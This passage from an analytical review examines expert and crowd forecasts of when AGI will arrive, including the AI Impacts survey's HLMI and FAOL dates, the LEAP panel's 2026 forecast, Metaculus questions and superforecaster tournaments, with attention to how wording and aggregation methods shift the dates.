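To account for the whole gap, the average respondent would have to see at least a 55% chance that something seriously disrupts science within fifty years. That seems far too pessimistic to be the usual view in the field, though a smaller chance could explain part of the gap.

**Doubts about physical work don't come close to explaining the FAOL date of 2116.** Respondents may think of occupations as physical and tasks as mental, which would make the FAOL date a forecast about robots. But just before the FAOL question, the survey asked them to name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, came third with 56, and management came fourth. If respondents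 had mainly been thinking about robots, builders and electricians would probably have topped the list. Respondents also gave even odds that AI could wire a new house by 2040, long before 2116.

**"Full automation of labour" sounds like a description of an economy.** Respondents may have imagined a world where nobody works, and so estimated when AI would be adopted, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. This could push the date back by decades, but hardly by 69 years. Factories took much less time than that to benefit from electric power.

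**The questions just before FAOL may have changed how people thought about it.** Respondents first had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would take longest to automate. They therefore had a job that is hard to automate in mind when they reached FAOL. People who got the HLMI question weren't asked these questions first, and may have pictured an AI that is generally better than humans without looking for a task it would fail at.

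If the warm-up questions caused much of the gap, the later date is in one respect the more careful answer, because both definitions depend on the last thing AI learns to do. But the warm-up could also make people focus too much on a single job and choose the wrong one. Mathematics was part of the category they named most often, and Todd observes that almost nobody predicted how fast AI would progress in it. AI Impacts could test whether the warm-up caused the gap by asking a random half of the FAOL group about FAOL before asking about specific occupations.

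Reporting on the survey usually hides the gap between the two dates. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has had far more publicity than the FAOL date. A newspaper could use the same survey to report that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 or by 2116, depending on which date it chose.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey asks about each milestone in two forms. For HLMI, half the respondents estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of it. The other half estimate how likely it is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person gets the same form throughout the survey.

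The two forms produced different results, even though both ask for points on the same curve. Among people who supplied years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. After Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each group, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for those who supplied years and 34 years away (2057) for those who supplied probabilities.

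The effect also appears for a single, easily imagined job. The median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by then. Among those asked instead for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups who, on average, gave quite different answers to logically the same question. Whichever form is used, the forecast moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the 50% point for HLMI 37 years away, and in 2023 even the form that produced later dates put it 34 years away.

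In other forecasts too, asking experts for a year may produce earlier dates than asking them for probabilities, even if their beliefs are the same.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplies three points, and AI Impacts has to turn thousands of such triples into one curve. It begins by drawing a curve through each person's points. Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a family of right-skewed curves that start at zero and have no upper limit. Two numbers determine each curve: the shape k, and the scale θ, which stretches it over more or fewer years. The chance of arrival within t years is

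F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total chance 100%. For a person who gave the years t₁, t₂ and t₃ for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, the computer looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(0.1 − F(t₁))² + (0.5 − F(t₂))² + (0.9 − F(t₃))²

The median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. For someone who gave those answers, a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives chances of 10%, 50% and 88% at those points, which is close to what the person said. The curve also gives chances for years the questions didn't cover, such as an 81% chance that HLMI arrives within 40 years.

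The fit isn't always this good, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every possible set of three points. Adamczewski found cases in which the fitted curve matched two of a respondent's answers but not the third. One person gave a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This happens partly because the formula uses squared errors, so the change from 90% to 99.98% counts as a miss of about ten percentage points, although it reduces the chance of not reaching the milestone in that time from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski recommends a more flexible curve that passes through all three points. This method is better, but it barely changes the combined forecast, because the bad fits are a minority and their errors partly cancel out.

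Averaging the respondents' years doesn't give a useful combined forecast, because some wrote "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years, so one "never" among a hundred answers adds a million years to the average. In the raw data, the average time to a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70.

So for each calendar year, they instead take the mean of all respondents' probabilities that the milestone will have arrived by then. Adamczewski prefers the median. An example with three invented respondents shows the difference this makes.

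| By the end of | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 5% | 20% | 90% | 38% | 20% |
| 2063 | 10% | 60% | 100% | 57% | 60% |
| 2123 | 30% | 95% | 100% | 75% | 95% |

In 2043, Chloe's high probability pulls the mean well above the median. By 2123, Ana's low probability holds the mean down, while the median is close to 100%. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. A median curve starts lower and ends higher than a mean curve, so it suggests less uncertainty about when the milestone will come.

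The mean takes account of everyone, including the minority who expect AI very soon, and a government preparing for the worst may care about that minority most. But the mean is barely affected by how extreme a person's opinion is. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second says 0.1% instead, a tenth of the original probability, the mean falls only to 5.05%. To avoid this, statisticians sometimes take the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 3.2% and 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use that method here because many respondents' curves were practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. He chose the median mostly for convenience and says he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

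For HLMI, the choice between mean and median changes the 50% year only a little. Among people who gave years, the 50% year is 2040 by the mean method and 2043 by the median. Among people who gave probabilities, it is 2057 by the mean method and 2063 by the median. The methods differ much more at the ends of the curve, as they do for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

The FAOL forecasts are harder to interpret because opinion is split. Adamczewski found that, for both 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents put the chance of FAOL near zero and another put it near 100%, so an average of 40% or 50% for either year is close to very few people's answers. The published date of 2116 is better understood as a balance between the two groups than as a year that many researchers had in mind.

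### One date or two

Since HLMI and FAOL ought to be nearly the same event, Adamczewski pools the answers to both. Using medians and flexible curves, Adamczewski gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 80% year is earlier than that of either HLMI (2110) or FAOL (2843) in the original analysis because the median ignores the long tail of people who expect to wait for centuries. Pooling alone couldn't produce this result, since the average of two curves always lies between them.

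Here is how the main choices affect the 50% year in the 2023 data.

| Choice | Resulting 50% year |
|---|---|
| HLMI, both forms of the question, mean | 2047 |
| HLMI, respondents supply years, mean | 2040 |
| HLMI, respondents supply probabilities, mean | 2057 |
| FAOL, both forms of the question, mean | 2116 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, both forms, median | 2073 |

Replacing the gamma distribution with flexible curves has too little effect to need a row. The wording of the milestone has by far the largest effect, and it probably also accounts for most of the difference between 2047 and 2073.

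Whether to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers depends on why they differ. If the same belief produces 2047 or 2116 depending on how the question is asked, a date in between is a reasonable estimate of that belief. Grace and colleagues similarly combine the two forms of the question. But if some respondents were dating a capability and others its adoption, 2073 mixes two forecasts and doesn't estimate the date of either event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling. Publishing both dates is less convenient for headlines, but it doesn't require anyone to decide first why the answers differ.

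Adamczewski is much surer that reports should show how far the respondents disagree. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave full automation a 1% to 60% chance by 2048 and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. The raw HLMI answers also differed widely. Among people who supplied years, the middle 70% thought HLMI would reach a 50% chance of arriving in 7 to 50 years, or between 2030 and 2073.

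The researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

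## What does the LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years. Each survey, or "wave", has five or six questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP pays prizes for accurate forecasts.

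The institute searched four fields for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In computer science, it invited the most-cited authors in several age groups and researchers with top-rated papers at leading conferences. In economics, it invited economists who study AI or are prominent in the profession generally. From industry, it chose people who had helped build leading AI models or who worked at well-funded AI companies, and from policy, research staff at institutes such as RAND and Brookings. It also approached everyone on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend colleagues.

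In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Twenty of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four fields' forecasts were small and rarely statistically significant.

Most people on the institute's lists never joined the panel. Of the 1,640 people listed from industry, 57 took part (3.5%), as did 96 of the 881 from policy institutes (11%). Employees of the companies that train the largest models made up 18% of the original list but 8% of respondents. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that includes many people who worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the list and 28% of respondents.

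The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups and less to answers from over-represented ones. The usual method, called raking, adjusts for one characteristic at a time, such as age or employer, and repeats the cycle until the panel roughly matches the original list on all of them. After weighting, 16% of the panel came from top AI companies and 12% had ties to Effective Altruism. The main findings hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. For example, if the company employees with time for a monthly survey expect less from AI than their busier colleagues, giving their answers more weight won't add their colleagues' views.

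The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters were in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Most of the public group had worked hard on the institute's earlier projects, and the group is weighted to resemble the US population. An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year before prizes, twice as much as a superforecaster. In the first three waves, though, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert.

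### The 2026 forecast

LEAP's AGI forecast comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it did. To count as AGI, a system has to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
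- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Supposing that it did, the experts' median forecasts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying each of these by 80% removes the condition, as it did for 2050 alone:

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
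|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall median at about 2057. The median would be slightly earlier if the chance per year is already falling by the 2050s, as it is in most timelines.

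Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, but their median year, conditional on that happening, was 2047. Their answers imply a 40% chance by 2047, three years before the experts reach the same figure. This order is a little surprising, because superforecasters tended to expect slightly less progress than the experts in the panel's first three waves. The gap is small, though, compared with the 26 years between a typical expert's own 25% and 75% years.

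The overall figures are approximate because the median of a set of products isn't generally the product of the medians. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 60%. They put the chance that it comes in 2050 or earlier, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 70% and 20%, but we don't know which panelist gave which of these answers. Here are two possible pairings.

| Before 2100 | By 2050 if before 2100 (one pairing) | Overall | By 2050 if before 2100 (another pairing) | Overall |
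|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 56% | 20% | 16% |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 50% | 30% |
| **Median: 80%** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** | **30%** |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% in both cases, but the median panelist's forecast is 50% in one and 30% in the other. With both answers from each panelist, one could calculate each person's overall chance and then take the median. Without them, "about 40% by 2050" reasonably summarizes the experts' views, but "2057" is not reliable to the year.

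The range from 2039 to 2065 also leaves out much of the disagreement. It combines the median answer for the 25% year with the median answer for the 75% year, so it shows how unsure a typical expert is, and not how far the experts differ from one another. Statisticians separate the two like this:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central estimates

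Across the questions in LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation came from individuals' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. If the AGI question is similar, the panel's combined forecast is about 1.4 times as spread out as a typical expert's. For example, if half a panel centred its forecasts on 2040 and the other half on 2070, each half's centre would be 15 years from the overall average. If each person's own forecast also had a standard deviation of 15 years, disagreement and individual uncertainty would each add 15², or 225, to the variance. The combined forecast would then have a standard deviation of √450, or about 21 years.

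A footnote in the institute's summary of Wave 8 defines AGI differently, dating it to the first year in which an AI product does better than the best human at "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks is easier than 90% of the tasks in every occupation, since all the failures could fall in a few professions. The footnote also has no price limit and doesn't require the panel to agree. It isn't obvious which definition would be met first. The main text gives the two detailed conditions as the definition behind the question, so it makes sense to treat 2050 as the date for those conditions.

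### Why LEAP's AGI comes late

The requirement that AI master "every occupation" probably delays LEAP's date more than any other part of the definition. An AI could outdo nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants and still not qualify because it fails at 15% of what architects do. The 90% rule allows for failure at a few hard tasks in each occupation, but AI must still meet the threshold in all of them. The date therefore depends on the desk job that AI masters last, which may be an obscure one with little written material to learn from. A forecaster who expects AI to master most office work in the early 2030s could still give a median of 2045 for LEAP's question.

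As with any long list of abilities, the delay is shorter if one advance brings most of them at once. We can't tell from the panel's median whether its members expect such an advance.

LEAP's price limit is easier to meet than the one in the definition of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people. If a week of an analyst's work costs an employer $2,000, LEAP's AGI may cost up to five times that, or $10,000, to do the same work. The limit delays AGI only if the first system good enough costs more than that to run. If that system costs 40 times as much as a person and its running costs halve every year, it would take three years to reach the limit. A system within the limit from the start would meet this part of the definition immediately, though its maker would still have to put it on sale.

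How long the panel will take to agree is harder to estimate. No panelist can test an AI against actuaries, translators and tax advisers themselves, so most will rely on published tests and employers' reports. This evidence takes time to collect, and it has to convince more than half the panel.

Panelists could also agree too soon, because they might be so impressed by a system that they call it AGI without checking every occupation. This is plausible, since people already disagree about whether current models are AGI. Early agreement seems less likely than late agreement if panelists stick to a definition this strict, but the possibility means that the panel's date can't be read as the date a system becomes capable enough plus a delay.

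Other parts of the definition make the date earlier. The standard is fixed at people's performance in 2025, so AI doesn't have to catch up with professionals who improve by using AI. The definition also leaves out physical work, so AI can meet it without better robots. LEAP asked about robotics in a separate wave.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

The question that the institute misreported came from Wave 1, in the summer of 2025. Panelists predicted how the panel would vote at the end of 2030 on whether AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. AI is a useful assistant in the slow scenario and can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress, about half for moderate and 23% for rapid.

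The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. In December 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far a predicted vote share can differ from a probability. The calculation here adapts titotal's example. Let p be a panelist's chance of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would call it rapid if it were, and b the share that would call it rapid if it weren't. Then

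expected share choosing "rapid" = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With p = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, the expected share is about 36%. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. A panelist with exactly the belief that the institute reported would therefore have answered about 36% rather than 23%.

We can also work backwards from the published 23%. With the same a and b, p would be only about 4%. But if the panel were slow to recognise rapid progress, so that a = 60% and b = 5%, p would be about 33%. We can't tell from the 23% alone which value of p is closer to what the experts believed.

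Many panelists may also have answered the simpler question, "How likely is rapid progress?" The question was three and a half pages long, mostly because of the scenarios, and titotal notes that it ended without reminding people what they had to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it. If enough others misread it too, the 23% mixes probabilities with predictions about votes, and no formula can separate them.

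The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. It wants to score forecasts, and people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas anyone can count a vote. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, argued that asking about the panel is useful when individuals are stubborn, because someone who would call any future "rapid" can still honestly predict what other experts will choose. He also pointed out that this was one question in a long report whose main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence.

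The institute did need something it could score, but people who read a survey of experts mostly want to know what the experts think will happen. titotal suggests asking panelists that directly, then adding a scorable question about the panel. This would take a few more minutes and show which panelists expect slow progress and which expect their colleagues to be wrong.

Wave 8 partly avoids the problem because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree, rather than a vote share. Their answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

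Yarrow Bouchard, who had first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional human help. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032, and an optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst didn't expect one until about 2035. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. If the lowest option already assumes a lot of progress, panelists may take that as a sign of what's reasonable to expect and raise their forecasts.

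One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario still counts as slow. This answers the complaint that some futures had no option, but not the worry about influencing people. The slow scenario now looks less ambitious for mental work. In it, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Bouchard's doubts about household robots are much less affected.

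The Wave 8 results are another reason not to read the 23% as a probability. The rapid scenario includes physical work and is set in 2030, yet the experts' 2026 answers imply only about a 20% chance of LEAP's non-physical AGI by 2039. Some of the gap may come from how the forecasts were defined and summarized. The 23% is an average, which a minority with high forecasts can pull up, while the AGI dates are medians. The scenarios also describe what AI can do, whether or not it is on sale, and the world only has to be closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one. Even so, it would be strange for the same panel to think rapid progress by 2030 more likely than AGI by 2039.

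### Has the panel changed its mind?

The published results contain only one AGI forecast, so 2050 can't be compared with an earlier LEAP date. Wave 8 did repeat a broader question from Wave 1, about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of the statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

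The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who completed both the 2025 and 2026 waves, nine months apart. The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

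These answers don't give a date for AGI, because a technology can change society as much as electricity did without matching professionals in every desk job, and AGI invented in 2039 might have little effect by 2040. The answers do suggest that the panel had gradually come to take AI more seriously by the spring of 2026.

The next two waves didn't produce a new AGI date. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Wave 10, which ended on 7 July, asked about health, growth and life satisfaction under the same scenarios. Panelists had to assume a given pace of progress, so their answers didn't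 depend on how likely they thought rapid progress was or how they expected the panel to vote. The answers therefore don't show whether panelists now expect AGI sooner.

The 2050 forecast dates from the spring of 2026, before OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and METR's November report on Anthropic. Todd, a panel member, says the panel's short-term forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. It would be reasonable to expect an earlier date if the institute asked again now, but how much earlier is hard to guess. AI also improved faster than most panelists had predicted between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but the average expert moved up by only a fifth of a level on Silver's scale.

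## What do forecasters say when they share one definition?

Metaculus has kept two questions about AGI open since 2020. Their wording has hardly changed, so the answers show how much the predicted date depends on who is forecasting and when.

The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In February 2026 its users gave a 25% chance of such a system by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By early December about 1,900 people had answered, and the median was 15 April 2030.

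### The two tests

To count as general AI, a single system has to do four things:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Judges exchange text, images and audio with the AI and with people, and try hard to work out which is which.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robot hardware.
- Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields.
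- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

Metaculus has made its test slightly easier by dropping a requirement to score 75% in every exam subject. The requirement appears in the wording copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, but not in the version saved in March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

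The question resolves after a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system can meet the conditions, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. The official date is the day somebody publicly described the system and its abilities. If the three voters took until 2033 to approve a system announced in 2031, the answer would still be 2031. In LEAP's AGI question, by contrast, slow agreement makes the date later.

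The easier question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), written by the user Anthony. It requires a system to pass a less demanding Turing test, of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. The system must also score 90% on sentences where it takes common sense to see what a pronoun refers to, and reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

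Some of these rules are hard for current models to meet for reasons unrelated to their ability. The training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more. Such a model could be disqualified even if it solved research problems in mathematics. AI companies also have little reason to test their best models on an old Atari game under these rules.

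Neither question has a recorded answer yet. The general question was still open in early December 2026, and the weak one was open when Metaculus last showed the two side by side, between July and October.

### What the harder test adds

The gap between the two medians is a rough measure of how much longer people expect to wait for the harder test.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
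|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | 3–4 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap also depends on which probability is compared. In the latest pair of forecasts, the date for a 25% chance of passing the weak test was 18 months before the date for the general one, but for a 75% chance it was seven years before. Forecasters may think the extra conditions would cause little delay if AI progressed quickly, and a long delay if it didn't.

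The robot seems to account for less than half of the gap. In early 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which requires no robot, was February 2029, about two-thirds of the way from the weak date to the general one. The general question adds the robot, exams and programming problems, and its median was only 14 months later. This comparison is rough because just 171 people had answered the Turing test question. The 14 months also shouldn't be read as the expected wait between passing the Turing test and building capable robots, since someone who expected both in 2029 would see little extra delay in requiring both.

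The gap also can't come only from added difficulty, because the general test leaves out the weak test's Atari game and its limit on SAT exams in the training data. A system could therefore pass the general test first.

A third Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The median between July and October 2026 was 28. Counting from September 2027, the median for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. It seems strange to expect superintelligence before a system that can pass some exams and build a model car. Only 357 people answered the third question, and adding one median to another isn't strictly valid. But the order makes some sense if forecasters think the robotics requirement, or the work of arranging the tests, will delay the general AI date even after AI has become extremely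 capable.

### Did the superforecasters use the same definition?

80,000 Hours compares the Metaculus forecast with those of two other groups. It reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048, and that the group Samotsvety gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. The groups' own reports show that the three used different definitions, though 80,000 Hours describes them as using the same one.

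The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), for four months in 2022. The participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, made forecasts, argued about them in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

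Superforecasters and experts answered the same question about "advanced AI", which required the two-hour adversarial Turing test, the exam questions, the programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*, but not a robot. Hadshar judges the question stricter than Metaculus's weak test and looser than its general one. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the experts' was 2046.

80,000 Hours gives the year by which superforecasters saw a 25% chance of AGI as 2048 in its text and 2047 in its table. Hadshar doesn't give that year, but reports a 5% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those two points reaches 25% in 2046, so either year is plausible.

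Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had surveyed AI researchers a decade earlier, would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years later than for advanced AI. The superforecasters may have expected Bostrom to demand more than the listed tests, or to take time to be convinced.

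After the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI again, this time defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, although those who replied had earlier given a median date of 2060 for advanced AI. They evidently thought an AI could pass every test on the list and still be far from replacing workers.

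The follow-up answers deserve less weight than the tournament's, because the forecasters weren't paid for accuracy and didn't discuss their answers in teams. Some answers are also contradictory. The superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Any such year before 2070 is also before 2100, so at least some of them must have given a lower probability for the longer period.

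Samotsvety (2023), a small group with an excellent forecasting record, used a different definition, based on its own version of the adversarial Turing test. The AI competes against a person whose general knowledge is in the top 5% and who can consult experts. It passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the human participants. The definition includes no robot, exam or programming test. The group told its members to follow the spirit of the definition rather than its exact wording.

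Eight members gave forecasts in January 2023. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 (80,000 Hours reports 28%) and a 63% chance by 2050. The year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving averaged 2041, but six of the eight chose years from 2034 to 2039, while the other two chose 2050 and 2060.

### Date, forecasters and definition

Comparing Samotsvety with the tournament's superforecasters changes all three things at once. Other comparisons come closer to changing one at a time.

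| What changes | What stays the same | Median dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecasters | The tournament's test, October 2022 | Superforecasters 2060, experts 2046 | 14 years |
| The definition | Metaculus, October 2022 | General AI 2040, weakly general AI 2028 | 12 years |
| The date of the forecast | Metaculus's general test | 2040 in October 2022, 2030 in December 2026 | 10 years |

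The choice of forecasters matters even more in a comparison of the tournament with Metaculus. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040, twenty years before the superforecasters' median for a test that Hadshar considers easier. Adding a robot requirement to the superforecasters' test could only have left their date unchanged or made it later, so different definitions can't explain why they were later than Metaculus.

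Selection probably explains some of the difference. People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who expect AI to change everything soon have more reason to answer one about AGI. 80,000 Hours thinks the site's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI. Samotsvety admits that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. The tournament's superforecasters had earned that title mostly on short-range political and economic questions, where assuming that next year will look much like this one is often accurate. That habit could make them too slow to expect a big change in technology.

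Months of discussion may also have brought the superforecasters closer together. During the tournament, the spread of their median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the AI specialists' spread grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have been persuaded by the best arguments, or those with unusual views may have given in to the majority. Only nine specialists answered, so their growing disagreement may mean very little.

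It's hard to say which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier test, on AI benchmarks, in which the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated and a different group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Both results are a reason to lean towards the earlier dates, though neither tests accuracy over decades.

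Samotsvety's forecasts show how much an estimate can depend on when it is made, even when nearly the same people make it. Its previous published estimate, from late 2022, gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. By January 2023, a very similar set of members gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. Samotsvety attributes the change to more time spent thinking, more experience with the latest AI systems, and less reliance on simple statistical rules that estimate the chance of a breakthrough from how long people have waited for it.

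A straight line through the tournament superforecasters' answers gives advanced AI roughly an 18% chance by 2042. Samotsvety's forecast was already higher in late 2022, at 32%, and later rose to about 50%. That rise accounts for a little over half of the final gap between the two groups. The rest comes from differences in the forecasters and the definitions, which can't be separated using these numbers.

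Forecasts can also move later. The Metaculus median for general AI went from April 2030 in early 2025 to June 2033 that October. It was still February 2033 in June 2026, but had returned to April 2030 by December. Because nearly two years had passed, the expected wait fell from about five years to a little over three. New forecasters can also shift the median, and the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 over this period.

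FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* finds a similar swing among well-known individual forecasters. The shared definition is roughly AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch concedes that it fits some of the forecasters only loosely. In 2025, several moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Metaculus users made their large move only after June.

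There is no 2026 forecast from the tournament's participants, so we can't tell whether they have moved as far. LEAP's superforecasters gave a conditional median of 2047 in the spring, but they were forecasting a product that outperforms professionals in every desk job. Metaculus users might also give a much later date for such a product.

A smaller crowd on Manifold, where people bet play money on their predictions, has forecast the same test using a copy of Metaculus's question. Its expected year in April 2026 was 2036, about three years later than Metaculus's. The two crowds may not disagree, because Manifold's figure is a mean, which the long tail of late dates pulls past the median.

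### Too strict and too lax

80,000 Hours argues that the Metaculus test is both too strict and too lax. It is too strict for anyone interested in office work or research, because an AI could do both without being able to assemble a model car, and robots currently lag behind software. It is too lax because no part requires weeks of independent work or a new scientific idea, so an AI could pass all four parts and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

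A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* points out that judges in a Turing test might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, for example because it answered too quickly or knew too much. The commenter adds that an AI could also pass the test and have little economic effect.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 was a new mathematical discovery, which the Metaculus test doesn't require, and it came before any system had passed that test. It doesn't bring the Metaculus question closer to being settled, but it means that adding mathematical discovery to the test would no longer delay the date. Requiring months of reliable independent work still might, while dropping the robot requirement could only make the date earlier. The 2030 median could therefore be too early or too late as a forecast of cognitive AGI, depending on which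 of those two changes has the larger effect.

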